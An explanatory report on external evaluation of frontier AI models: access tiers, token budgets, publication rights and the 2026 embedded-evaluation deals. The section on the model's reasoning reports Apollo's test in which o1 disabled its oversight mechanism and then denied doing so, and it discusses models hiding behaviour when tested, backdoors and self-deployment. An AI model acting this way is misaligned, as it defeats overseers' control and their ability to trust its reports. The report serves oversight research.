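Further training calls for more caution. In the previous section's example, a good test that found nothing lowered the chance of a dangerous capability from 20% to 2.4%. If there is a one-in-ten chance that later training added the capability, the chance that the released model has it is about 12%, and most of that comes from the later training. Positive findings carry over better, since safety training may teach a model to refuse without removing the capability. Findings about behaviour, such as a tendency to deceive, may not carry over, whether they are positive or negative, because later training is often meant to change behaviour.

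The evaluator should ask the developer what it changed after the checkpoint, then repeat the most relevant tests on the released model with the same prompts and settings. The repeat has to be large enough to detect a change that would matter. If a model gets about half of 200 questions right, a five-percentage-point change between versions could easily be chance, so "no significant difference" would offer little reassurance. An evaluator with two successive checkpoints, as SecureBio had for GPT-5.5, can at least see whether results were still changing. If there is no time before release, the evaluator can repeat the tests through the public service afterwards and update the report, but it will need the developer's help with any that require a version without safeguards.

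### The minimum a report must state

- **Identifier:** the most exact one available. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) gives "gpt-5.6-sol-20260709" instead of just GPT-5.6 Sol. For an unreleased checkpoint, the developer's internal label will do, with the date the evaluator received it.
- **Date:** the first and last days of testing, and any change of version in between.
- **Interface:** website, app or API, and the company that served the model. If the evaluator used more than one, the report should give the number of answers from each.
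- **Safeguards:** which were on, which were off, and which the evaluator couldn't determine.
- **Settings:** reasoning effort, system prompt, tools, and limits on the length of answers, along with how the evaluator scored answers that never arrived.
- **Known differences from the released model:** what the developer said it had changed, what the evaluator checked for itself, and which results it repeated on the released version. If the developer wouldn't say what had changed, the report should state that too, and limit its conclusions to the version tested.

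## What the evaluator was allowed to see and use

An evaluator who can read a model's reasoning and the developer's own test records can detect far more than one with an ordinary account, even when both test the same version of the model. An evaluator's access tier is the level of access they had. Finding no problems at one tier doesn't rule out those that the next tier exposes.

### Queries, with and without safeguards

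An evaluator at the lowest tier of access sends the model questions through the public service and reads the answers. With the safeguards on, the answers show what ordinary users can get rather than what the model is capable of. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that query limits may also leave too few answers for reliable statistics. An evaluator with only public access also has to start after the release, too late to influence it.

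A developer can remove these obstacles by switching off its filters and supplying a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Suppose a helpful-only model answers 80 of 100 dangerous questions correctly and the public version answers five. The safeguards are then blocking most of the correct answers, and anyone who finds a way past them may get much closer to 80. An evaluator with access only to the public version would report the five, and readers couldn't tell whether the safeguards had blocked the other answers or the model was incapable of giving them.

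A null result on a helpful-only model is much stronger evidence, but the evaluator may have asked the wrong questions, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Queries are also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is one eight-digit number, an evaluator trying numbers at random would need tens of millions of attempts.

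### The model's reasoning

Access to the raw chain of thought helps an evaluator tell whether a model failed a task or chose not to do it. The model may also write there that it thinks it is being tested. Apollo Research worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might have reflected awareness of the tests rather than honesty.

Apollo's tests of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024 show what an evaluator loses without access to a model's chain of thought. In one test, o1 looked for the settings that controlled its oversight, disabled the oversight mechanism, and denied it in a follow-up interview. Apollo couldn't read o1's chain of thought, so it asked the model to summarise its reasoning. OpenAI warned in o1's system card that it was unclear whether these summaries were faithful, and there is little reason to trust a model's account of its motives when it has just lied about its actions.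 Apollo could still report that o1 had disabled the oversight, because it could see what the model had done. But in the runs where o1 left the oversight alone, Apollo had no good way of knowing whether it had considered disabling it.

Harmless reasoning text is reassuring only if harmful reasoning would have appeared there too. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) therefore treats this as something a developer has to establish. It lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods used to align or control it or its successors:

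1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. The company would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

An evaluator with the raw chain of thought can begin to test the second and fourth claims, but needs the company's records to test the first and third.

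### Fine-tuning and model internals

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a chosen set of examples. A little fine-tuning may bring out an ability that prompts alone didn't reveal, so an evaluator who couldn't fine-tune the model can't rule out such an ability from a null result. This matters most when users can fine-tune the model themselves, either by downloading it or through a service the developer sells. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so the report should describe the training data. A model that explains a dangerous procedure after training on 1,000 examples of it may not have known the procedure before.

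Some evaluators can see log-probabilities, which give the chance the model assigned to each possible next token. Suppose a harmful answer consists of three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 in turn. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model produces this exact answer. An evaluator without log-probabilities who asked the question 500 times would have only about a 5% chance of seeing it. The calculation works only for wordings that the evaluator thinks to check, and a harmful answer can be worded in many ways.

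An evaluator with full access to a model's internals can see its activations (the numbers the network computes as it works) and its gradients (measures of how small changes would affect the output). Evaluators can use these to search systematically for changes that bring out a hidden behaviour. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods found dangerous capabilities that ordinary queries had missed. Evaluators can also train probes, which are simple programs that look for patterns in the activations, such as signs of dishonesty. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a joint paper by researchers from Apollo Research, MIT, Harvard and elsewhere, argued that safety audits need methods of this kind. Probes make mistakes, so an evaluator who relies on one should report how often it was right on known cases.

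### Company records and staff

An evaluator with complete access to a finished model can still learn little from it about what happened during development. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks may arise inside the company long before release, for example if a model deploys itself without authorisation or tampers with its successor. The chance that anyone would notice depends partly on whether the company monitors every internal use, which an evaluator can't learn by questioning the model.

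Apollo Research has proposed "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine the later stages of a model's training. They would look at intermediate checkpoints, the model's attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received, the training data, and the company's response to warning signs. An evaluator who finds that a model repeatedly earned rewards for disabling a check on its work has good reason to worry, even if the finished model behaves well in tests.

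The developer's own test results are also useful, though the amount of detail shared with evaluators varies widely. OpenAI once formally assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This was better than nothing, but METR couldn't use it to judge how good the internal tests were. An evaluator with full transcripts can check whether a model failed because the task was beyond its abilities or because the developer's test was badly designed. But if the developer chooses which transcripts to share, the evaluator can't rule out that worse ones exist.

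Staff can tell an evaluator things that aren't in any document, for example that a monitor was off for a month or that nobody follows a written procedure. "They tell you what you're missing," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR. An evaluator who reads only documents can miss such problems even when the documents are consistent. But employees may be less candid in interviews if their managers know who spoke, so a report should say who chose the interviewees.

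Employee-like access combines all this with the freedom to look around. Anthropic describes embedded evaluators who watch models being trained, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and talk directly to staff. The main advantage is that evaluators can find problems they didn't know to ask about. Even then, a null result can't rule out problems that staff have missed or discuss only where evaluators can't see.

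### Three access levels and the EU code

Under the EU's code of practice, "appropriate" access for outside evaluators may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative processes", but the code doesn't specify what access any of these involves. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the EU code | When it might be suitable |
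|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries and outputs | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Substantial | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full activations and gradients, and more flexible fine-tuning | Comprehensive | More innovative processes | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

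The classification covers the time an evaluator gets and the information they receive about training data, the set-up of the released product, internal evaluations and safety measures. For safety measures, minimal information is a list of the safeguards and known weaknesses. Substantial information adds how well the filters perform and the thresholds at which they act. Comprehensive information includes direct access to the filters and the data used to train refusals.

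The match with the EU code is the researchers' own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. Under that interpretation, a developer could offer the lowest of the three levels and still claim to follow best practice, though a regulator might well disagree.

The levels are helpful for negotiating access but too coarse for reporting it. "Black-box" covers both an evaluator who can only query the guarded model before release and one who has a helpful-only version, earlier checkpoints and the raw chain of thought. As the o1 case suggests, the second evaluator could detect far more. Access to the model and information about it also don't always increase together. Transluce will be able to query several OpenAI models and read their reasoning, which is black-box access, but it will also review many internal transcripts and the company's safety case. The four types of information don't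 include conversations with staff. A report that uses the label "AL1" should therefore also list the specific access and information the evaluator had.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have real reasons to limit evaluators' access, most of them about security. Outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator's notes on fine-tuning or on weaknesses in the filters would help an attacker if they leaked, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry technical know-how from one to another. Someone at the company also has to supervise evaluators, often just before a release, when staff are busy.

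Many of these risks are manageable. Evaluators can study a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can issue temporary accounts and log what visitors do. OpenAI will also screen Transluce's embedded staff for security problems and conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues conclude that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, partly because companies often volunteer for outside assessments. That is a weak argument for deep access, since most of those companies gave only limited access.

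Evaluators need some protection from developers too, because a developer that sees the test questions in advance could train its model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) discusses ways to protect both sides with cryptography and special hardware. One option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where an evaluator can run a private test on a private model. Enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and privacy tools need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large computations.

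A good reason for a limit doesn't make a null result stronger. If a developer withholds the helpful-only model because it fears a leak, the evaluator still can't measure what the safeguards conceal. The report should include the reason because it matters when readers judge the developer's conduct, but it shouldn't affect how much weight they give the test.

### Whether more access means better evidence

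Soon after the companies promised deeper access, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) asked how to make sure the results would be useful. Deeper access lets an evaluator achieve a higher detection probability, but doesn't guarantee it.

Suppose a developer gives an evaluator access to 100,000 transcripts, and 20 of them show a model sabotaging its work. An evaluator that reads 1,000 at random has only an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. Readers therefore need to know how many transcripts the evaluator examined and how it chose them, because the number available can make the evaluation sound more thorough than it was. A targeted search could do much better than a random sample, and an evaluator that knows the company's systems is more likely to search in the right places.

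Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of METR's work at Anthropic that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Apollo Research strongly favours embedding evaluators in AI companies, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack resources or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions.

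Deeper access can also make a finding harder for the public to check. Anyone with an account can repeat a test on a released model, but almost nobody can repeat an analysis of a company's private training records. Apollo may not publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

On balance, more access should give evaluators better evidence about risks inside a company, because tests of a finished model can hardly detect those risks. But a well-designed test through the public service may be enough to find out what the public can get out of a released chatbot.

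### The arrangements of autumn 2026

The agreements that followed the September pledges differ a great deal, though companies and journalists describe all of them as embedded evaluation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for several of them at length in the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

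| Developer and evaluator | Team and duration | Scope | Main limits on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people, from October 2026 | Risk assessments, using internal tools and systems | Roughly those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models subvert control in training, tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints; pre-approved staff; no internal Slack |
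| OpenAI and METR | — | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitors, agreed in outline | One training run in the first phase; no internal Slack |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests; no internal Slack |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | Monitoring and debugging training by analysing model internals | Work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; no internal Slack |

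Anthropic's arrangement is the broadest. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, METR's team has company hardware and workspace, and nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. That comparison is more informative than "employee-like" because employees of the same company can have very different permissions.

At OpenAI, METR's remit covers one chosen run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, sample checkpoints, and examine the model's attempts at tasks along with the monitoring records. A null result could be quite strong evidence about that run, but it would be weak evidence about other runs, which may have used different tasks and rewards.

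Unlike the other three, Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements, though it will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but readers shouldn't count it as a fourth independent check on the company's claims.

Von Arx told NPR that none of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem to be allowed to interview staff. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage employees who have something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

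Transluce has disclosed that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It plans to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment that has broader access, though the details aren't final.

### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing about the scope of their arrangement. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports OpenAI's response. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He also said that OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence its decision during their talks. Sarah Friar,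 the chief financial officer, told Axios that OpenAI had acted on safety and not just talked about it.

Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced in November, and that the announcement already fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge of "employee-like" access. It judged the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Apollo had said before the dispute that the pilot's terms didn't meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

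The November announcement gives Apollo's complaint some support. OpenAI had said that METR's first assessment would cover a single training run. For the first stage of Apollo's work, it promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", relevant training data and test results, monitoring systems, and behaviour that those systems had flagged. Giving Apollo access to only part of one model's training would be a very narrow reading of that list. But the word "selected" gave OpenAI wide discretion, and the announcement divided Apollo's work into two stages. Chen was talking about initial access and Meinke about the full scope, so OpenAI may have planned to start small and add more later. It isn't clear from their public statements which of them is right.

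The difference greatly affects what Apollo could conclude. Records from one part of one model's training might show whether that part rewarded subversion. They couldn't show whether any model attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using it, which is one of the four claims Apollo set out to assess. Even for the claim about training, finding nothing would be much weaker evidence than it would be with full access. Suppose a problem is equally likely to have arisen in any of five parts of a model's training, and Apollo would detect it 90% of the time in a part it could examine. If Apollo could examine all five parts, finding nothing would lower a 20% chance of a problem to 2.4%. If it could examine only one, it would have an 18% chance of detecting a problem, and finding nothing would lower the 20% only to 17%.

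### Recording what was agreed, delivered and refused

An evaluator should state what the developer agreed to provide, what it provided and when, and which requests it refused. A report on Apollo's pilot that described only the agreement would be misleading if OpenAI delivered less than it promised, and one that described only the final access could be misleading if important records arrived in the last week.

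Apollo Research can disclose the limits on its work at OpenAI under its meta-transparency right, which it calls an essential part of the pilot. Apollo plans two reports, each listing the questions it couldn't assess. If OpenAI declines to confirm something that Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce has promised more specifically to publish what further access it requested, whether OpenAI approved or declined each request, and how those decisions affected its findings.

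The most useful record would link each refusal to the conclusion it affected. For example, an evaluator could write that it asked for logs of internal use, received none, and so could not assess whether models had attempted subversion during that use. Readers would then know which claim remained untested, which they could not learn from a statement like "OpenAI declined some requests." The reason for each refusal should appear beside it, in the developer's own words if possible.

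Such a record still leaves out anything the evaluator didn't know to request. An evaluator with employee-like access can look for itself, but one that has to ask for each item depends on the developer to say what exists. The developer could supply a list of its relevant models, training runs, monitoring systems and internal tests, including those it won't let the evaluator examine. The evaluator could then report that it had examined, say, two of nine training runs, even if the names of the other seven had to stay confidential.

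## How much time, computing power and effort went in

Even an evaluator with excellent access can find only what it has the time, staff and computing power to look for. Evaluators often report that effort as a single figure, usually the length of the project. METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic took 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026), so the work came to about 28 person-weeks. The length of a project doesn't show this total, since ten people working full-time for the same 11 weeks would have put in 110 person-weeks.

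Evaluators have limited calendar time with the model, staff hours, computing power per task, and time to interpret the results before release. A shortage of any one can lower the chance that they detect what they are testing for, and a surplus of another often can't make up for it.

### What each budget limits

Calendar time limits how often an evaluator can correct mistakes. Elicitation is a cycle of running a test, finding what went wrong, changing the prompt or the tools, and running the test again. If each cycle takes two working days, a three-day evaluation allows only one, while a four-week evaluation allows ten. Evaluators can save some of this time by writing and debugging their tests before the model arrives. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government testing bodies, recommends that they also decide on the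 experiments and draft the report in advance.

Staff hours determine how many of a model's failures evaluators investigate. A model may fail because it misread the instructions, put its answer in the wrong format or refused without saying so, and an average score doesn't show the cause. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to read the transcripts of failed runs. At ten minutes each, reading 1,000 transcripts would take one person about four weeks. Software can scan them much faster, but a person still has to check a sample of its judgments.

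Computing power per task limits how long a model can keep trying. Evaluators usually cap the tokens, turns, running time or cost of each attempt and choose how many attempts to allow. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 23% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 92% chance in 50. But more attempts don't help if each one is too short. A model capped at 2.5 million tokens per attempt will always fail a task that takes 30 million.

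Evaluators have to interpret their results in the time left before the release. An evaluator who notices something odd the day before can't repeat the test, and the developer can't do much about it either. Even after 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were still unsure what to make of it.

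### How scores rise with larger budgets

Until recently, evaluators lost little by capping tokens. Models soon lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from an error, so longer runs mostly just cost more. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with Irregular, suggests that this changed with the models of November 2025. UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private cybersecurity tasks, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on its own. Both gave the models software for keeping track of earlier work that no longer fitted in their working memory. Older and newer models both improved with the larger budgets, but the newer ones improved more. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

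Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at two million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. At that rate, an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would report 17.5%. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards at 25%, the model would trigger them when tested with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million.

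The experiment had clear limits. It covered only cybersecurity, the samples were too small to give precise success rates, and the researchers couldn't fully separate the contribution of the models from that of the software around them. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a later study that extended the work to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, performance rose by about 22% as the budget increased from one million tokens to as many as five million. Results elsewhere varied:

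| Tests | Token budget | Effect of the larger budget | Had scores levelled off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's short cybersecurity tasks | 10 million to 50 million | First solutions to about 8% of tasks | No, the latest models scored higher still above 100 million |
| Simulated networks to attack | 10 million to 100 million | Gains of up to 59% | No |
| TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 1 million to 10 million | About 25% better performance | Not on TerminalBench, even at ten times the usual public budget |
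| HealthBench (healthcare) | The usual range | Little | Yes, for every model |

Feedback probably explains the difference. A model can run its code or try an attack, see that it failed and try something else, but it can't check medical advice this way. Even within software engineering, some tasks may gain little from very large budgets, as earlier results from METR suggested.

Token caps affect the longest tasks most. Across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cybersecurity tasks of their own, the researchers found that the fewest tokens any model needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and a one-hour task took millions. AISI estimates that the best recent models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, meaning the length of task they complete 80% of the time, is about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours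 with 50 million. The trend in time horizons over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

### Scores that were still rising

If a score is still rising when testing stops, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Evaluators can check for this by scoring the same runs at several budgets.

Null results are harder to check this way. One of UK AISI's simulated attacks, called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who tried 5, 10 and 20 million would have recorded no completions. That would have looked like a limit of the models, even though the token budget was too small.

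Partial progress is more informative than a count of complete attacks. When UK AISI tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, the average number of steps completed within 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run at any token budget reached step 22, so counting only complete attacks would have given every model a zero and hidden this improvement.

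If a model's score levels off above zero as it gets more tokens, the model may have reached its limit, or the software around it may have kept it from using the extra tokens, for example by failing to preserve its earlier work. An evaluator should try different software before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

There can still be good reasons for a low cap. UK AISI caps token use at 2.5 million when it estimates time horizons because, without the cap, the latest models succeed so often on its short tasks that it can't calculate a horizon. The cap also lets it compare models on equal terms. It acknowledges that the cap and its simple software lead it to underestimate what the models can do. The figures are therefore useful for following progress but a poor basis for ruling out a dangerous ability.

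### From days to months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from several months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation saves staff hours and may well have improved routine tests, but it helps less with finding capabilities that nobody has yet thought to test for.

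Later projects have mostly been longer, though they also cover more.

| Evaluation | Calendar time | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, July and August 2025 | 22 days to preliminary results, 28 to release | — |
| SecureBio on GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Eight days for two checkpoints | — |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | 11 weeks | About 2.5 full-time |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks planned | — |
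| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months planned | Six people |

Evaluators on the embedded projects examine training records, internal tests or a whole company's research, so they may spend less time on any one question than SecureBio spent on biology.

The EU's code of practice requires "adequate" time for testing. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example for most serious risks and most methods, not as a fixed minimum. That includes designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. The same standard applies to outside evaluators, unless the developer can show that a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or can't find anyone qualified.

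METR's work on GPT-5 just reaches 20 business days if one counts every working day from the arrival of the first checkpoint to the day before the release. SecureBio's eight days fall well short, but that alone doesn't prove a breach, because the code allows exceptions and SecureBio could have prepared its tests beforehand. The code also requires adequate staff, engineering support and computing power, but gives no numbers. Its most demanding provision may be that the quality of elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve. An evaluator who stops at 2.5 million tokens will struggle to meet that standard if an attacker can easily afford 50 million.

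### The same null result after three days and after eleven weeks

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator tests whether a model can attack a company's network from start to finish, which would take an expert about 20 hours, and reports that the model never succeeded. A capable model would have succeeded only if the evaluator's software worked well with it and the token limit allowed it to finish. The table lists invented but plausible probabilities for these two conditions and their product, the detection probability. The last column applies the earlier formula for a reader who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model had the capability.

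| Evaluation | Software works well | Enough tokens | Detection probability | Chance of the capability after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three days, 2.5 million tokens | 50% | 10% | 5% | 19% |
| Eleven weeks, 2.5 million tokens | 95% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Three days, tests prepared in advance, 50 million tokens | 80% | 85% | 68% | 7% |
| Eleven weeks, 50 million tokens | 95% | 85% | 81% | 5% |

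If a model fails during a three-day evaluation on a small budget, the evaluator can say only that it failed with those tools and that many tokens. That isn't a good reason to release the model without safeguards. If the model still fails after 11 weeks on a large budget, the evaluator can reasonably conclude that a small, skilled team with similar resources would probably fail too. This conclusion doesn't cover a group with a year to work, and it will weaken as tokens get cheaper and more people can afford longer runs.

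The length of the project is a poor guide to the strength of the result. With too few tokens, eleven weeks of work give a result hardly stronger than three days would, while three well-prepared days with enough tokens give a far stronger result than either. For a different question, such as whether staff follow a monitoring procedure, the number of tokens would hardly matter and the extra weeks would help a great deal.

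### Choosing what to test with limited resources

NAAIMES accepts that evaluators have limited time and money, and leaves open which practices a poorly funded evaluator should put first. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises some guidance from INESIA, France's AI evaluation institute. INESIA recommends that evaluators first ask what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They should then run light tests to look for signs of a problem worth pursuing, and state the limitations in the report.

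It makes sense to base the amount of testing on the decision it will inform. If a developer has already committed to its strongest safeguards whatever the capability tests find, another week of those tests won't change the decision, and the evaluator would do better to spend that week trying to break the safeguards. Light testing needs more care, because not finding a capability doesn't justify stopping if the capability appears only after 30 million tokens.

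Tests that use little computing power are much better at ranking models than at finding their limits. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a 2024 study by Perlitz and colleagues, who cut the computing power used for HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking. They suggested using the computing power saved to test the leading models more closely. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities could do something similar by running every task with little computing power to catch bugs, then using far more on the few most worrying tasks.

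Tokens may also be a smaller part of the cost than evaluators expect. At the 50-million-token limit, UK AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would therefore cost about $10,000, probably less than a month's pay for the engineer who runs them. The hardest work costs more, and AISI mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild a piece of software. Staff time is harder to reduce. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists quality checks such as transcript analysis as work evaluators should do even when resources are limited.

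### The figures a report must give

- the dates when the model arrived, when testing began and ended, and when the developer released the model, with any days when the evaluator had no working access
- total staff hours, and roughly how many went into elicitation and into reading transcripts
- the limits on tokens, turns, tool calls, running time and cost for each attempt, and the share of attempts that ended because they hit one
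- the number of attempts per task, and whether one success was enough or the score was an average
- the prompts, settings and software the evaluator tried, and whether it tuned them on different tasks from those in the final score, since tuning on the same tasks can inflate the result
- scores at two or more budgets, or partial progress where the model never succeeded, with a plain statement of whether performance was still improving
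- the number of days between the final results and the release, and any analysis or repeat tests that the evaluator had to leave out

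## Who could change, delay or block the report

After finishing the tests, an evaluator usually has to show the developer a draft. The contract determines what the developer may do with it, from pointing out a mistake to stopping publication. Readers need to know which powers the developer had, even if it used none of them.

### Publication rights, from weakest to strongest

The weakest right allows the developer to read the draft before publication and prepare a reply, but not to change anything. Readers lose almost nothing, although the developer can publish its own account of the findings first. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, at least for results it considers suitable for the public, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

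A right to comment lets the developer ask for changes, which the evaluator may refuse. Comments often correct errors. They can also shift a report's tone without altering any finding, for example if the evaluator agrees to change "probably" to "possibly" in a dozen places. An evaluator can let readers judge the comments' effect by describing the changes it made after receiving them.

The harm from a delay depends on when it falls. A two-week delay leaves users uninformed for two weeks if the model is already on sale, but if the release is ten days away, it makes the report too late to influence the release. A delay with no fixed end can work as a veto. OpenAI's rule that results about an unreleased version stay confidential could have this effect.

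A developer may also have the right to redact information in defined categories. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. With such a list, an evaluator can challenge a redaction that fits no category, and readers know roughly what may be missing. The categories still need narrow definitions, because a developer could describe almost any detail of its training methods as intellectual property.

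A right to redact any non-public information is much broader, since nearly everything an evaluator learns through special access is non-public. If an evaluator learned from a developer's internal logs that a monitor had missed 30 of 100 sabotage attempts, the developer could remove the number, the description of the monitor and any mention of the logs. The evaluator might still be able to say that it considers the monitoring weak, but readers would have to trust that judgment without seeing the evidence. METR wrote its two November reports on Anthropic under a right of this kind. It could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence behind them.

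A developer with a publication veto can block the whole report. The earlier example of 100 models, in which a veto left each published report as reliable as before, assumed that the developer could only accept or reject a report. In practice, the developer can also offer to approve the report if the evaluator drops a section, so a veto can let the developer redact the report even if the contract never mentions redaction.

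The last right is to keep the terms themselves secret, and it does the most damage because readers can't know that the other rights exist. In the earlier examples, a clean report left a 2.4% chance of a dangerous capability if the evaluator was free to publish, and a 12% chance if the developer silently removed half of all bad findings. Suppose half of all evaluators work under each arrangement. A reader who can't tell the two groups apart has to assume a chance of about 7.5% for every clean report. That understates the risk when the developer removes findings and overstates it when the evaluator is free to publish, so a developer that gave its evaluator complete freedom gets no credit for it. If the developer also has a veto, it can block a report without anyone outside learning that the evaluation took place.

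### Undisclosed sponsor control in clinical trials

Medical researchers have measured how often published papers leave out such terms. Drug companies pay for many clinical trials. An ethics committee approves the plan for a trial, called the protocol, before the trial starts, and this plan often states who controls the data and the publication. Readers of the journal article rarely see the protocol.

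In *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (2006), Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues compared 44 trial protocols with the published results. Ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved the protocols in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the protocols restricted the investigators' right to publish. In 22, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these restrictions. The researchers found similar restrictions in a second set of protocols from 2004.

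A reader who assumed the authors were free to publish, because nothing in these articles suggested otherwise, would have been wrong ten times out of eleven. The reader also couldn't tell which trials required the sponsor to approve the manuscript and which had milder restrictions. The study measured what sponsors were entitled to do, not how often they did it, and some may have approved every manuscript unchanged. The sample was also small and came from one part of Denmark, and medical journals have since asked for fuller disclosure. But the comparison is good evidence that authors don't reliably volunteer such restrictions. An AI evaluator who was free to publish should therefore say so, because readers can't safely infer it from the absence of a warning.

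### The veto that Anthropic didn't use

METR's review of 20 October 2026 shows how much an evaluator can settle with a short disclosure. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic had a veto and a right to redact but had used neither, and that METR had changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the draft. In response to Anthropic's comments, METR had made minor wording changes, clarified some points and improved part of its methodology.

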